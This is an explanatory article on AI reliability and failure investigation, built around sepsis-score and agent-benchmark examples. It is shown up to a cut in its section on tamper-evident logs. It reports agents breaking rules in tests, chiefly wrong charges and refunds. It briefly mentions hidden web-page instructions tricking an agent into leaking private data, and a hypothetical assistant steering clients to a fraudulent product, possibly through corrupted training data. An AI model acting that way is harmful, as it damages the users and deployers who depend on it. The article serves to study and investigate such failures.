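# Reliability of AI systems in high-stakes decisions and the investigation of their failures

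## What counts as a failure when an AI system takes part in a decision?

An AI system takes part in a decision when its output informs or replaces a person's choice. The output may be a score, label, recommendation, text or action. Banks use such systems to approve credit, and hospitals use them to rank patients by urgency. When one of these decisions harms someone, an investigator must determine what part, if any, the system played. The methods for doing this come from the older fields of accident investigation, reliability engineering (the study of how and how often products fail) and digital forensics (the recovery of evidence from computers). All three fields start from a definition of failure, and a bad outcome alone does not meet that definition.

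### From data to harm

In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old woman comes to a hospital's emergency department feeling weak and confused. The hospital uses a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a scale from 0 to 100. Her score is 12, shown in green, and the doctor sends her home. An ambulance brings her back the next morning in septic shock, and she spends a month in intensive care.

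The doctor's decision is the last step in a process that begins with the records of past patients, including who developed sepsis. A company used those records to train a model, a mathematical function that turns a patient's measurements into a number. Software fetches the measurements from the hospital's records, passes them to the model, compares the result with a threshold and displays the output on a screen. The doctor reads it alongside everything else known about the patient, then decides. An error can occur at any step, and a later step can cancel it or let it through.

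*Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines the provider as the body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer as the body that uses the system in its own work. Here the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. A hospital that builds its own score and puts it into service under its own name is both. The distinction matters to an investigator because the provider knows how it built the model, while the hospital knows what its laboratory sent that afternoon and what its staff did.

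### Reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety

Engineers define reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", wording that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes from an international standard in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). In ordinary speech a reliable system is one that is usually right, but the engineering definition requires somebody to write down the requirement and the conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a description of the users and inputs it covers, and evidence, which is no longer valid once the system or its surroundings change.

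People usually report accuracy, or closeness to the true value, as an average, which doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently AI agents, systems that take a series of actions with tools, complete a task. Each task is run several times and scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at that task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that are both right 90% of the time can therefore differ in consistency. An agent that solves the same nine tasks out of ten on every run and always fails the tenth has a consistency of 1, and a user can learn not to give it that task. If an agent instead has a 10% chance of failing at any task on any run, its consistency is 0.64 and users can't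 predict when it will fail.

Rabanser and colleagues studied 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen much faster than overall reliability. Their measure of reliability includes robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used two sets of test tasks and one software setup for each, so the size of the gap may differ with other tasks or setups.

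NIST's list defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, and a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A reliable system is not necessarily robust or safe. For example, a program that runs exactly as required for years without interruption can be dangerous if the requirement was bad. An unreliable system may also do little damage, as with a sepsis program that crashes every few days and shows "no score, use clinical judgement".

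### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday language. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error, so naming the fault is a judgement.

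Suppose the sepsis program uses lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The model takes lactate in millimoles per litre, but the hospital's laboratory reports it in milligrams per decilitre, so one line of code divides every value by nine. The fault is that this line does not check the unit first. It can lie dormant for years, until the laboratory buys an analyser that reports in millimoles per litre. The program then converts the woman's lactate from 4.0, a worrying value, to 0.44, a reassuring one. The 0.44 in memory is the error, and the resulting green 12 on the screen is the failure.

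Avižienis and colleagues treat the failure of one component as a fault in whatever depends on it, so the chain repeats one level up when the doctor receives the wrong score as a bad input. If the doctor had worried about the patient's confusion and kept her in overnight, the hospital would not have failed, even though the program had.

Avižienis and colleagues also define correct service by what the system is for, which a written specification may describe badly. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail, and people may recognise this only when they see the consequences. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". A narrower term, malfunction, means a departure from the specification. Another, faulty output, means an output that is wrong for the case at hand, whether or not the system malfunctioned.

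A model that learns from data often produces faulty outputs without malfunctioning. If the specification requires the score to catch 85 of every 100 sepsis cases, the 15 misses are faulty outputs, but none of them shows a malfunction. An investigator cannot tell from a single miss whether the system fell short of its specification, because that takes statistical tests over many cases.

A failure is also different from an incident, the term used by regulators and public databases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an incident and finds that they disagree about near misses, where harm almost happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts them. The AI Act's "serious incident" covers only harm that occurred, although it does not require a malfunction. If the doctor had kept the woman in and treated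 her in time, the same unit mistake would qualify for the database but would not be a serious incident under the Act. The near miss and the month in intensive care have the same cause, so the choice of definition affects whether anyone looks for the fault.

### Five situations that look alike

The woman's family sees a low score, a discharge and an emergency. At least five different stories fit those facts.

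The program may have malfunctioned. The unit mistake is a malfunction if the specification required the program to accept either unit. An investigator would find 4.0 in the laboratory's record and 0.44 in the program's log, and would see the score jump when the correct value is entered. Only the provider can repair the code, though the hospital can switch the score off the same day. If the specification instead required hospitals to supply milligrams only, the program handled its input as specified, and the hospital has to correct what its laboratory sends. The code and the harm are the same in both cases, so whether the program malfunctioned depends on what the specification required.

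The program may also have met a specification that was itself wrong. Suppose the woman takes steroids, which can mask a fever. The specification lists temperature among the inputs, but nobody thought to add steroid use. Every value in the log is correct and current, a second run gives a score of 12 again, and the code follows the specification. The evidence of the error comes from other patients on steroids whose scores were also too low. The provider has to rewrite the requirement and probably retrain the model. Until then, the most the hospital can do is stop using the score for patients on steroids.

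A program can also work correctly on bad or outdated input. If the data feed delivered blood results from a visit three weeks earlier, 12 may be the right score for the woman's condition at that time. The timestamps on the inputs would show that the results were old. The hospital or its records supplier is responsible for repairing the feed, and the provider could help by making the program reject old values. Pan and colleagues describe a similar case in a workshop, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no component appears to have failed when examined alone.

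In another version, the hospital used the score outside its intended purpose. The provider designed it for patients already on a ward, with several hours of measurements, but the hospital switched it on in the emergency department. To establish this, an investigator compares the hospital's settings with the manual and the provider's other documents, including promotional and sales materials, which also help define the intended purpose under the AI Act. If a brochure shows the score being used in an emergency department, that use could fall within the intended purpose, and the problem could then be the provider's. Otherwise, the hospital has to withdraw the score from that department or get evidence that it works there.

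Finally, a person may have misused a sound output. The woman's score could have been 71, but the doctor had opened the record of the patient in the next bay and read that patient's correct score of 12. Access logs would show which record was on the screen and when. The hospital could retrain the doctor, and the provider could print the patient's name in large type beside the score. The AI Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use that departs from the intended purpose but that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Opening the wrong record in a crowded department is at least as foreseeable as such misuse.

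Real cases may combine these. Avižienis and colleagues observe that system failures often result from several coexisting faults. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of agent incidents into the system's design, the context of use and the agent's own mistakes in handling a task, because different people can correct different causes. When hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into leaking private data, the developer can filter inputs better and the user's organisation can block the page, without either waiting for the other.

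### The three questions

An investigation of the woman's case has to establish whether the system did what its designers meant it to do, why it produced a 12, and whether the 12 changed the doctor's decision. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) similarly describes investigators as reconstructing what a system did, why it did it, and which part of the system or its supply chain contributed to the outcome.

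Knowing whether the program malfunctioned does not settle whether it contributed to a bad decision. A program that worked as designed can still be at fault, as the patient on steroids shows. And if the doctor signed the discharge before opening the score, the unit mistake had no effect on this patient, though it still endangers the next one.

An explanation of the output has the same limits. An investigator may establish that a low lactate value pulled the score down, but the value could be low because of the unit mistake, because it was three weeks old, or because the woman's lactate really was normal that afternoon. The investigator also can't tell from the explanation whether the doctor looked at the score.

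Proving that the doctor relied on the score of 12 would not answer the other two questions, since people can rely on a sound output and still get a bad result, as the doctor with the wrong record did. Whether the doctor would have kept the woman in hospital without the score is a causal question that needs separate tests.

How confidently investigators can explain a failure depends on what they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe three investigations of a hypothetical incident in which a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider has the model and its training data, so it can test whether corrupted data caused the behaviour. The firm that deployed the assistant has logs and stored documents but cannot look inside the model. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs must infer the cause from them, with much less confidence. The three may report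 different causes, with different levels of confidence, even if all of them are careful.

### Learning and liability

How an investigator uses the answers depends on the purpose of the inquiry. In aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability, under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The United States protects this separation by law. Under *§ 835.2 Definitions* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, no one may use any part of the official accident report that states the probable cause in a suit for damages arising from the accident.

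England has a counterpart in health care, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023 and does not assign blame or liability. A statutory "safe space" protects what people tell its investigators. HSSIB expects to move into the Care Quality Commission, the health care regulator, if Parliament passes the legislation. In *New blueprint for healthcare investigators could save lives*, Rosemary Lim of HSSIB criticises inquiries that blame individuals or recommend retraining and so miss poorly designed systems and incompatible technology. Such an inquiry would identify the doctor who opened the wrong record but leave the small type on the screen uncorrected.

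Unlike a learning investigation, a court or disciplinary panel must decide whether a particular person or company breached a duty, on evidence that the other side can challenge. Where a mistake may come from incompetence, Avižienis and colleagues expect a board of inquiry or a court to judge whether it amounts to malpractice. Either process can finish without doing the other's work. For example, a court can hold the hospital liable without changing the screen, while a learning investigation can recommend a date beside every blood result without deciding whose negligence, if anyone's, left it out.

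For AI, the two purposes have not yet been separated. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems in use, discusses a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to bring the aviation model into the AI Act. Incident reports would be kept separate from liability, and independent bodies would investigate the incidents. The reasoning is that companies will withhold reports that can be used against them, and that regulators who investigate their own field may let politics influence their findings. This protection can burden injured people, because where the law bars the official finding of cause from a damages suit, as US law does after air accidents, the claimant has to prove the cause again from other evidence.

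## Did the system perform as designed?

An investigator needs a written account of the design to compare with what happened. The provider's statement of intended purpose describes the use, users and conditions the system was designed for. The requirements express that purpose in figures, such as the share of cases the system must catch. Test results record how one version of the system performed against those figures, and on which data. The instructions for use describe the inputs the system needs and when the deployer should not rely on it.

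A system's design often allows for more error than people expect. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* describes an index from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, that scores adult patients from 0 to 100 by their risk of dying within a year. Epic set the bottom of the medium-risk band at 15 so that about half of the patients who die within the year would score at or above it, which means the index classes the other half as low-risk by design.

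Epic gives its customers a detailed brief on the index but does not publish it, so an outsider may have nothing to check the system against. Epic warns in the brief that the index may work less well for cancer patients, because hospital records do not reliably record cancer stage in a form the model can read. It reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86 for cancer patients, compared with 0.89 to 0.90 for its test data from three sites. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so random scoring would give 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists a Stanford study of 1,283 patients with metastatic cancer, in which the index reached only 0.73. This result does not establish a malfunction, because Epic had warned about cancer patients and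 because people who all have advanced disease are harder to rank than a mixture of early and late cases.

Test results can also be wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues measured agents on τ-bench, a customer service simulation, they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or other errors in the other 24. The agents' accuracy was much higher on those 26 tasks than on all 50.

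### Why one wrong output proves no malfunction

A conventional program often has a specification for every case. A payroll program must deduct the tax that the official tables give, so one wrong payslip shows a malfunction. Nobody can write such a rule for a model that detects bleeding in brain scans, because nobody can state exactly which patterns of pixels amount to a bleed. That is why the provider trains the model on examples. The provider tests the model on scans that experts have labelled and specifies an average, for instance that it catches 90% of bleeds. As with the sepsis score, a single miss therefore cannot show a malfunction.

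Some requirements apply to each case. If the specification requires the program to reject scans from an unsupported machine, accepting even one is a malfunction. To check whether the program met an accuracy requirement, the investigator has to count errors across many cases.

Suppose a hospital reviews its last 40 patients with a confirmed bleed and finds that the tool missed 9. At the specified rate it should have missed about 4. If each case independently has a 10% chance of a miss, the number of misses X follows a binomial distribution, and

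P(X ≥ 9) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(40 − k), summed from k = 9 to 40, ≈ 0.015.

C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 cases the tool misses. A tool that met its specification would miss five or more cases in 37% of such reviews, so that result would be unremarkable. It would miss nine or more in only 1.5% of reviews, or about one in 65, so nine or more misses would be good reason to investigate.

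A tool that meets its specification produces nine or more misses in 1.5% of reviews. The chance that a tool with that many misses is defective also depends on how common defects are, so it is not simply 98.5%. Suppose one hospital in 20 has a deteriorated tool that misses a quarter of bleeds, while the other 19 have tools that meet the specification. A deteriorated tool produces nine or more misses in 70% of reviews. About 30% of the hospitals that found nine or more misses would then still have a sound tool.

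If the tool did miss more bleeds than expected, there are several possible causes, and only some are malfunctions of the tool. Its performance may have drifted, in which case the misses should become more frequent over time. The hospital may treat a different population from the one in the provider's tests, perhaps with smaller or older bleeds, so the investigator would compare the two groups. A broken data feed would tend to produce misses that begin on one date or come from one scanner.

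What prompted the review also matters. If it was a family's complaint, the case that started the review is bound to be a miss. Without that case, 8 misses remain in 39 cases, and the chance that a sound tool would do at least that badly rises from 1.5% to 3.7%. Selection also affects which hospitals' results people hear about. If 50 hospitals with sound tools each review 40 cases, there is a 54% chance that at least one finds nine or more misses, and people will hear about that one. Investigators can correct for both problems by setting aside the cases that raised the suspicion, deciding in advance how to choose new ones, and counting the misses again.

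Finding fewer than nine misses can also be falsely reassuring, because a tool that missed 20% of bleeds, twice the specified rate, would still produce a count that low in 59% of reviews of this size.

### Control charts and drift tests

A hospital that counts its misses every month can notice a change before anyone complains. The usual tool is the control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s for factories. The hospital plots the share of misses each month around a centre line at the expected rate p, with limits at p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. With p at 10% and 40 bleeds a month, the upper limit is 24.2%, so 10 or more misses in a month would be above the limit and suggest a change.

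The wide limits keep false alarms rare. A sound tool would trigger an alarm about once in 200 months, while a tool whose miss rate had doubled would trigger one within four months on average. But if the miss rate rose only to 15%, the chart would take about 15 months to signal. A cumulative sum chart is better at catching a small, lasting change. Each month the hospital subtracts a reference value, here 6, from the number of misses and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it turns negative. Months with 7, 8, 7 and 9 misses would give totals of 1, 3, 4 and 7. An alarm set at 5 would sound in the fourth month, although no single month reached 10 misses.

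Both charts require data on which patients really had a bleed, and those data may arrive weeks later. Drift tests on the inputs can run at once. One common measure, the population stability index, divides an input's values into bands and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share) over the bands. Under a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a total above 0.25 is a large shift. When the laboratory in the sepsis example changed its unit, the share of the program's lactate values below 0.5 might have jumped from 2% to 95%. With just two bands, split at 0.5, the index would be about 6.4.

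With many thousands of records, a statistical test of a model's inputs detects differences too small to affect anyone. It can also miss a dangerous change in what the inputs mean. For example, if a new treatment lowers patients' temperatures without curing the infection, a model that relies on fever will miss more cases. Each temperature would still be within the usual range, so only the patients' outcomes would reveal the problem.

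### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, and its AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred (67%). It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

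Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to two choices in the model's development. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies apply, and removed scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the disagreement to the definition and timing of sepsis and did not call Epic's analysis wrong. The model may therefore have performed as designed by Epic's definition, but it was designed to predict sepsis at the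 point where clinicians recognised it, which is too late for an early warning.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later work there that tested how the timing of the scores affected the model's accuracy in 77,000 adults. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the scores reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis, through the tests and treatments in the record.

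Performance also depended on the hospital. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

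Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first version used the same fixed weights everywhere. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second combines many decision trees, trains on local data and learns from a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers compared it with the moment clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

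The new version is clearly better, but it is harder to specify. Catching 60% of sepsis cases would require an alert threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a patient with a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. With thresholds set this way, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at the four sites had sepsis. A requirement to catch 60% of cases therefore means little unless it specifies the hospital and the threshold. Epic also recommends disregarding scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. A low score for one of those patients would not show that the tool had malfunctioned, but the patient would still have had no reliable warning from it.

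A model already in use is harder to study because its alerts may lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. These are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model can help to create the cases it then appears to predict. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates from earlier years, which makes a large effect unlikely. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Investigators therefore have to find out which version produced a score before they look for tests of that version. Epic told Vaidya, a health care journalist, that it already advises customers to validate and customise such models locally.

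### The assumption that AI works

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites the sepsis model as one example of a wider pattern. Raji and colleagues argue that policymakers, scholars and even critics of AI usually assume that a deployed system works. Research on fairness, for example, often tries to balance fairness against accuracy, as though the model would be accurate without adjustments for fairness. Raji and colleagues want people to ask first whether the product works, because if it doesn't, there is no benefit to weigh against the harm.

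From a public database of more than 800 controversies, they selected 283 between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology led to the reported harm, and sorted the causes into four groups:

- **Impossible tasks**, such as inferring criminality from a face, which no amount of engineering can make work.
- **Engineering failures**, which include poor design, bad data and missing safety features, as in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.
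- **Failures after deployment**, when conditions or users differ from what the designers expected. Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.
- **Communication failures**. Amazon said that police should set its face-matching product to a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, but had promoted it with thresholds of 80% or 85%.

The paper also explains why the usual standards of comparison are incomplete. Fitness for the intended use is a poor test if nobody could build a system for that use. A vendor's performance claims may be true and still not solve the customer's problem, and stakeholders' expectations are so broad that they include every ethical objection. After a lawsuit forced Idaho to disclose its formula for limiting care payments to people with disabilities, it emerged that the developers had discarded two-thirds of the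 records before fitting the formula because those records were so faulty. An investigator who checked only whether the software calculated the formula correctly would have missed this and passed the system.

The 283 cases show that AI products fail in many ways and that existing law covers some of these failures. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. The cases cannot be used to estimate how often AI products fail, because the database collects controversies and leaves out systems that work without controversy.

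The paper's doubts about language models have held up less well. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that by November 2026 the five best models answered 96% to 98% of a set of elementary questions correctly on a single try. The harder question for such systems is whether they succeed on every try.

### Why average success hides inconsistency

If an agent completes a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds on all of k runs is p^k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) sets out this measure, which researchers write as pass^k. It falls quickly:

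| Success on one run | All of 5 runs | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, instead of pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If p is the success rate of a single run, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an agent with a 90% success rate and ten runs, pass@k is almost 100% and pass^k is 35%. A high pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test ten drafts and keep the best one, but a company whose agent issues refunds needs a high pass^k because it has to accept the result of every run.

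These formulas apply to one task at a time. Across many tasks, failures may cluster on a few of them, as with the agent that always failed the same task in ten. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A run counted as a success only if it left the right records in the database and changed nothing else. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have completed almost none of them on all 20 runs. It completed 47.5% of them every time because its failures were concentrated on some of the tasks. Kimi-K3, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded on 57.4% of runs, about nine percentage points fewer than Claude Opus 5, but completed only 17.6% of tasks every time, about 30 points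 fewer.

Inconsistency affects easy questions too. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on all 16, while Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 91.2% to 63.0%. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. The researchers had picked questions that earlier models sometimes failed, so the error rates are probably higher than for everyday questions of the same difficulty.

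A system's benchmark score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks are not. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tested models five times on each programming task, Claude Fable 5.1 had the least consistent results on individual tasks, but its overall score was the steadiest because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. The choice between them depends on whether the user can check several attempts.

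Measuring inconsistency also takes repetition. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 in all five. Its scores varied on 25% of the 87 tasks, but when the researchers repeated the exercise on 50 of them with the same settings, scores varied on 46%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs from differences between tasks, and both from uncertainty in the estimate.

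### Measuring more than consistency

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it, and the results still varied. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. This variation in order makes an agent harder to audit even when it succeeds.

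Researchers measured an agent's robustness by dividing its accuracy under a disturbance by its normal accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Most agents coped well when tools failed or data changed format, but several did markedly worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. An investigator who tidies up a user's request before rerunning a task may therefore get a result that doesn't reflect how the agent handles the original wording.

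Predictability has two parts. Calibration compares an agent's average stated confidence with its actual success rate, while discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which tasks it will fail. Recent models are much better calibrated than older ones. Their discrimination improved on the customer service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks.

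Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide a rare disaster. To compute safety, they multiply the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of the breach and subtract the result from one. The newest models broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach in customer service. Another language model judged the breaches, so the safety score includes that model's errors.

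Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate reliability measures would be unnecessary for an agent that is always right, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is a poor one.

Agents appear less robust under harsher conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with versions that contained hazards in the agent's surroundings. Scores for the five models that did best on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. All 13 models that ran each task four times lost more from tasks they now failed on every attempt than from tasks they now completed only sometimes, so retrying would not have recovered most of the losses. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the mild disturbances in their study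 covered only part of what agents meet in use, so a good robustness score holds only for the disturbances tested.

If a provider replays a task after an incident and it succeeds, that is weak evidence that the failure was a fluke. Even 20 successes in 20 independent runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the provider would need about 300 runs without a failure, under the conditions in which the agent failed.

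## What must be recorded while the system runs?

A provider can rerun a task under the conditions in which it failed only if someone recorded those conditions at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows the chatbot's advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the product unsuitable for the customer's income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model gave the advice, which instructions and settings it ran with, and who had approved them. Ojewale and colleagues observe that companies often scatter this information across configuration files, development tools and email threads.

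### The record of one decision

A complete record of one such conversation might look like this, with invented details:

| Item | Entry for 4 March 2026 | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | 14:02:09: "I earn £31,000 and my contract ends in June. Which mortgage suits me?" | Did the assistant perform as designed? |
| Retrieved documents | Product sheet for the two-year tracker, version 7 | Why did it produce this output? |
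| Full prompt | Template 12, which includes "recommend one product", plus the question and the sheet | Why did it produce this output? |
| Model and software version | Model mortgage-2026-02-11, app 4.3.1 | Did it perform as designed? (The version determines which test results apply.) |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 4471 (both control the randomness of the wording) | Why did it produce this output? |
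| Output | 14:02:12: "The two-year tracker would suit you. Speak to an adviser before applying." | All three |
| What the user saw, and when | 14:02:13: the first sentence, with the second behind a "more" button that the customer did not press | Did the output change the decision? |
| What the user did | 14:09:40: applied for the two-year tracker | Did the output change the decision? |
| Later changes | 6 March: the bank loads version 8 of the sheet, in force since 2 March, which excludes people on fixed-term contracts | Did it perform as designed? (Today's system differs from the one that answered.) |

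An investigator can see from this record that the assistant used a product sheet two days out of date, that it had been instructed to give a single product, and that the customer never opened the warning. If the system had recorded only the question and the answer, the case would look like a simple mistake by the model.

A system that calculates a sepsis score, which has no prompt or retrieved documents, must record each measurement both as the laboratory sent it and as the model received it. Without both versions, investigators would miss a mistake in the units.

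Timestamps need the same care. The doctor may have opened the score and signed the discharge only minutes apart, and if the two systems recording these events have clocks that differ by five minutes, their logs can show the events in the wrong order. A draft standard on AI logging from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) tells developers to justify the precision of their timestamps and, where feasible, to keep log entries in the order of the events.

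The draft also tells developers to use risk to decide which events to log. That keeps logs small, but a hospital that logged only alerts would have no record of the woman's score, because a green 12 doesn't trigger one. ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

Some questions can only be answered by looking at many records together. In another of Ojewale and colleagues' scenarios, a health system notices that patients with abnormal test results are getting late follow-up, and that their doctors often used an AI assistant to draft the visit notes. Reviewers would need records from many visits to find out how often doctors accepted the drafts with few edits.

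*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records eight things about each action an AI agent takes, including the action the model proposed, the command that actually ran, any rule check or human approval in between, and the effects. The proposal and the command need separate entries because the surrounding software can change or block the proposed action.

### The order in which evidence disappears

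Much of this evidence exists only for a moment. Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first, for example by copying a machine's memory before its disk. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the shortest-lived evidence to the most durable:

1. The memory of the accelerators, the chips that run the model, which the next request may overwrite.
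2. The full context the model received, including its instructions and any retrieved documents. It usually vanishes with the request unless the deployer logs it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which investigators can recover only if someone was already capturing them.
4. The memory of the host computer and of the software that coordinates the model.
5. Logs of requests and responses, if the deployer had switched logging on.
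6. The document store that the system searches, which changes whenever someone adds or removes a document.
7. Records of an agent's actions, and whatever the agent has saved in its own memory.
8. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
9. The training data and the history of how the developer produced the model.

Investigators should first collect the most short-lived evidence they can reach, even if more durable evidence would explain more. The first three items will be gone by the next day, so the deployer has to decide to record them before anything goes wrong.

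The weights and training data last longest and often explain a failure best, but they usually stay with the provider, where the injured person and often the deployer can't get them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the volatility–reachability inversion. No standard procedure exists for providers to disclose such evidence. In the hypothetical case of the fraudulent financial product, the regulator learns that the provider has already updated the model, so the regulator has only transcripts and version names.

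Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their method on a body of real investigations, and the order of items can change in practice. For example, a log that the deployer deletes after 30 days may disappear before anyone edits the document store.

### Tamper-evident logs

A log that survives is useful as evidence only if nobody has rewritten it. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, computes the hash of entry n as

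hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of entry n),

where SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. In the sepsis case, three entries might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

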